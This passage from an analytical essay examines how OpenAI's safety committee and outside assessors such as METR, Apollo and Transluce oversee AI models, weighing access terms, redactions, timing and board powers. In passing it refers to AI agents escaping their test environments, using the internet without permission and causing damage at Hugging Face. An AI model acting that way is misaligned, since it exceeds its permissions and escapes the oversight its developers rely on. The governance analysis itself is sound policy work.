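| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share as they would with colleagues | Apollo may talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved |
| Control over publication | No veto. Redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
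| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether they were justified | Apollo and Transluce may explain how they affected the conclusions |

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but concluded that the terms broke Altman's pledge.

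The limits on assessors' conversations with employees look the most damaging. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. These rules could discourage an engineer who saw something in May and was nervous about saying so. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally, and that no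 standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

Anthropic's terms are more generous, but they have not made its evidence public. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could at least tell readers how much was missing. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, not only the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier, though the assessment may have run under separate terms.

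The most important term for OpenAI's directors, though it has drawn little attention, is that the SSC will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and one of those did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The committee should therefore learn about such models from Transluce even though the public won't.

The work also covers the right stage. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. METR will study OpenAI's largest recent training run of one type and look for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors missed.

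Timing is the weak point. A six-week pilot lasts almost as long as the whole period from the first sign to the break-in, so a report at the end could arrive after the damage. Transluce may take concerns directly to the SSC, but it describes that right in connection with disputes over access, redactions and other conditions. It is less clear whether it could telephone Kolter about an alarming finding in the second week. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Delaying publication is reasonable, since a description of an open security hole helps attackers, but there is no good reason to make directors wait as well.

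In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects a comparison by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of assessors such as METR to bank examiners. Gyges's most serious objection is that METR isn't independent, because it acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it accepts free use of those companies' models. It also has only about 35 employees. Gyges puts METR's lack of authority last, but it seems the strongest point, because an AI company can turn its assessors away, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

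An assessor who wants to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the company, and 35 people can't watch several large companies. But examiners with full legal powers worked inside Wells Fargo for years before 2018 and achieved little, so independence wasn't enough there either. An assessor whose job is to inform the SSC doesn't need much authority, because the committee can already stop a release. It would help if only the SSC, not OpenAI's managers, could end an assessor's access.

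### No agreed measures and no FAA

A sceptic could say that these comparisons make AI look easier to oversee than it is. Boeing's directors could have asked whether an aircraft met known standards, and a specialist regulator had examined it. There is no agreed measure of whether an AI model is safe, and no agency certifies one before its developer tests it. On this view, a committee can receive perfect reports and still not know what they mean. INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call* argued after the 2023 dismissal that no group of six people could have the competence and range of views to decide how fast and how safely such a technology should develop. It said industry bodies or governments should decide instead.

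David Robinson, who had led OpenAI's safety reporting, argued in the essay about his resignation, summarised by Constantin, that AI companies should learn from nuclear power stations. These use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. OpenAI replied that it is tightening security in its research and testing systems and making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage.

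Robinson's reactor comparison is more useful than the Boeing case for designing a test environment, where a second barrier might have held when the first failed. It is less useful to a director reading a report, because reactor operators know which readings mean trouble and a director may not know which findings do.

The objection is strong against the claim that a board could certify a model as safe, but much weaker against the modest claim that directors should hear when something has plainly gone wrong. No one needed a theory of AI safety to see that agents were using the internet without permission, and the most damaging fact about Theranos was just as simple.

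Measures are also improving. In early 2026 METR examined several companies at once, using their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies monitored those models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the exercise is designed to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone is about to release a model. Each company got a private report. If the SSC received such a report on OpenAI twice a year, it could at least see whether the risks were getting worse.

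AI has no equivalent of the FAA, but the FAA helped Boeing's directors less than they supposed, because it relied on Boeing's own employees. An AI regulator would at first rely on company employees too. That is a reason to place the regulator's own staff inside the companies, though directors would still need information in the meantime.

### Too many reports

Shapira and colleagues' warning about overloaded boards applies especially to a company that runs huge numbers of tests. California alleges more than 80 losses of control, and OpenAI has contacted over 100 outside organisations. If each of these produced a notice within 24 hours, directors would soon learn to ignore the notices and would struggle to tell a serious one from the rest.

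That is a good reason to send notices to full-time staff first, with a rule about which ones go to a director the same day. Repeats of a known problem could go into a weekly count. A sudden rise in the count would be news, as would a second escape by a method OpenAI thought it had blocked.

Frequent reports to the board can also be short. A three-line message about an escaped agent would add little to the hundreds of pages that directors of large companies already get before a meeting. Enrique Hernandez, who chaired Wells Fargo's risk committee, needed one accurate total and didn't get it. Kolter could ask every month how many times agents left their test environments and how many tests ran without monitoring. The internal auditors could then check the figures, since a manager who knows that directors watch a number has a reason to define it favorably.

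The overload argument is still a reason to limit what OpenAI adds. If OpenAI could adopt only one of these reforms, full-time staff would be the best choice, because the others mostly give the same five people more to read.

### Knowing and being unable to act

The hardest objection to answer is that information may not help the board. OpenAI's directors decided in November 2023 that they knew enough to dismiss Altman, but within days he was back and most of them were gone. Ram Mohan notes that about 90% of the employees had threatened to leave. INSEAD Knowledge adds that Microsoft was ready to hire them all, and judges that the founders had set the board up to fail.

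The SSC's powers are smaller and so easier to use. Few people would resign because a committee asked for three more weeks of testing, and Kolter's testimony suggests that the SSC has already obtained delays. The 2023 board had no comparable intermediate option written into an agreement with a state. The Federal Reserve's asset cap on Wells Fargo had a similar advantage because it steadily hurt the bank without shutting it down.

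But the SSC's smaller powers depend partly on the power to replace Altman. If managers resisted the committee over something they cared about a great deal, such as a major launch before a public share offering, the Foundation could go to court or replace the Group's directors. Those steps would carry an implied threat to replace Altman, but everyone at OpenAI remembers that the board fired him in 2023 and he returned within days. The committee may therefore prevail only on matters that managers care less about.

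Ram Mohan suggests having a successor ready before dismissing a chief executive. If the board can name the replacement the same day, employees have less reason to panic and investors have less reason to intervene. OpenAI's directors had no successor ready in 2023. They appointed an interim chief executive and then rushed to find another.
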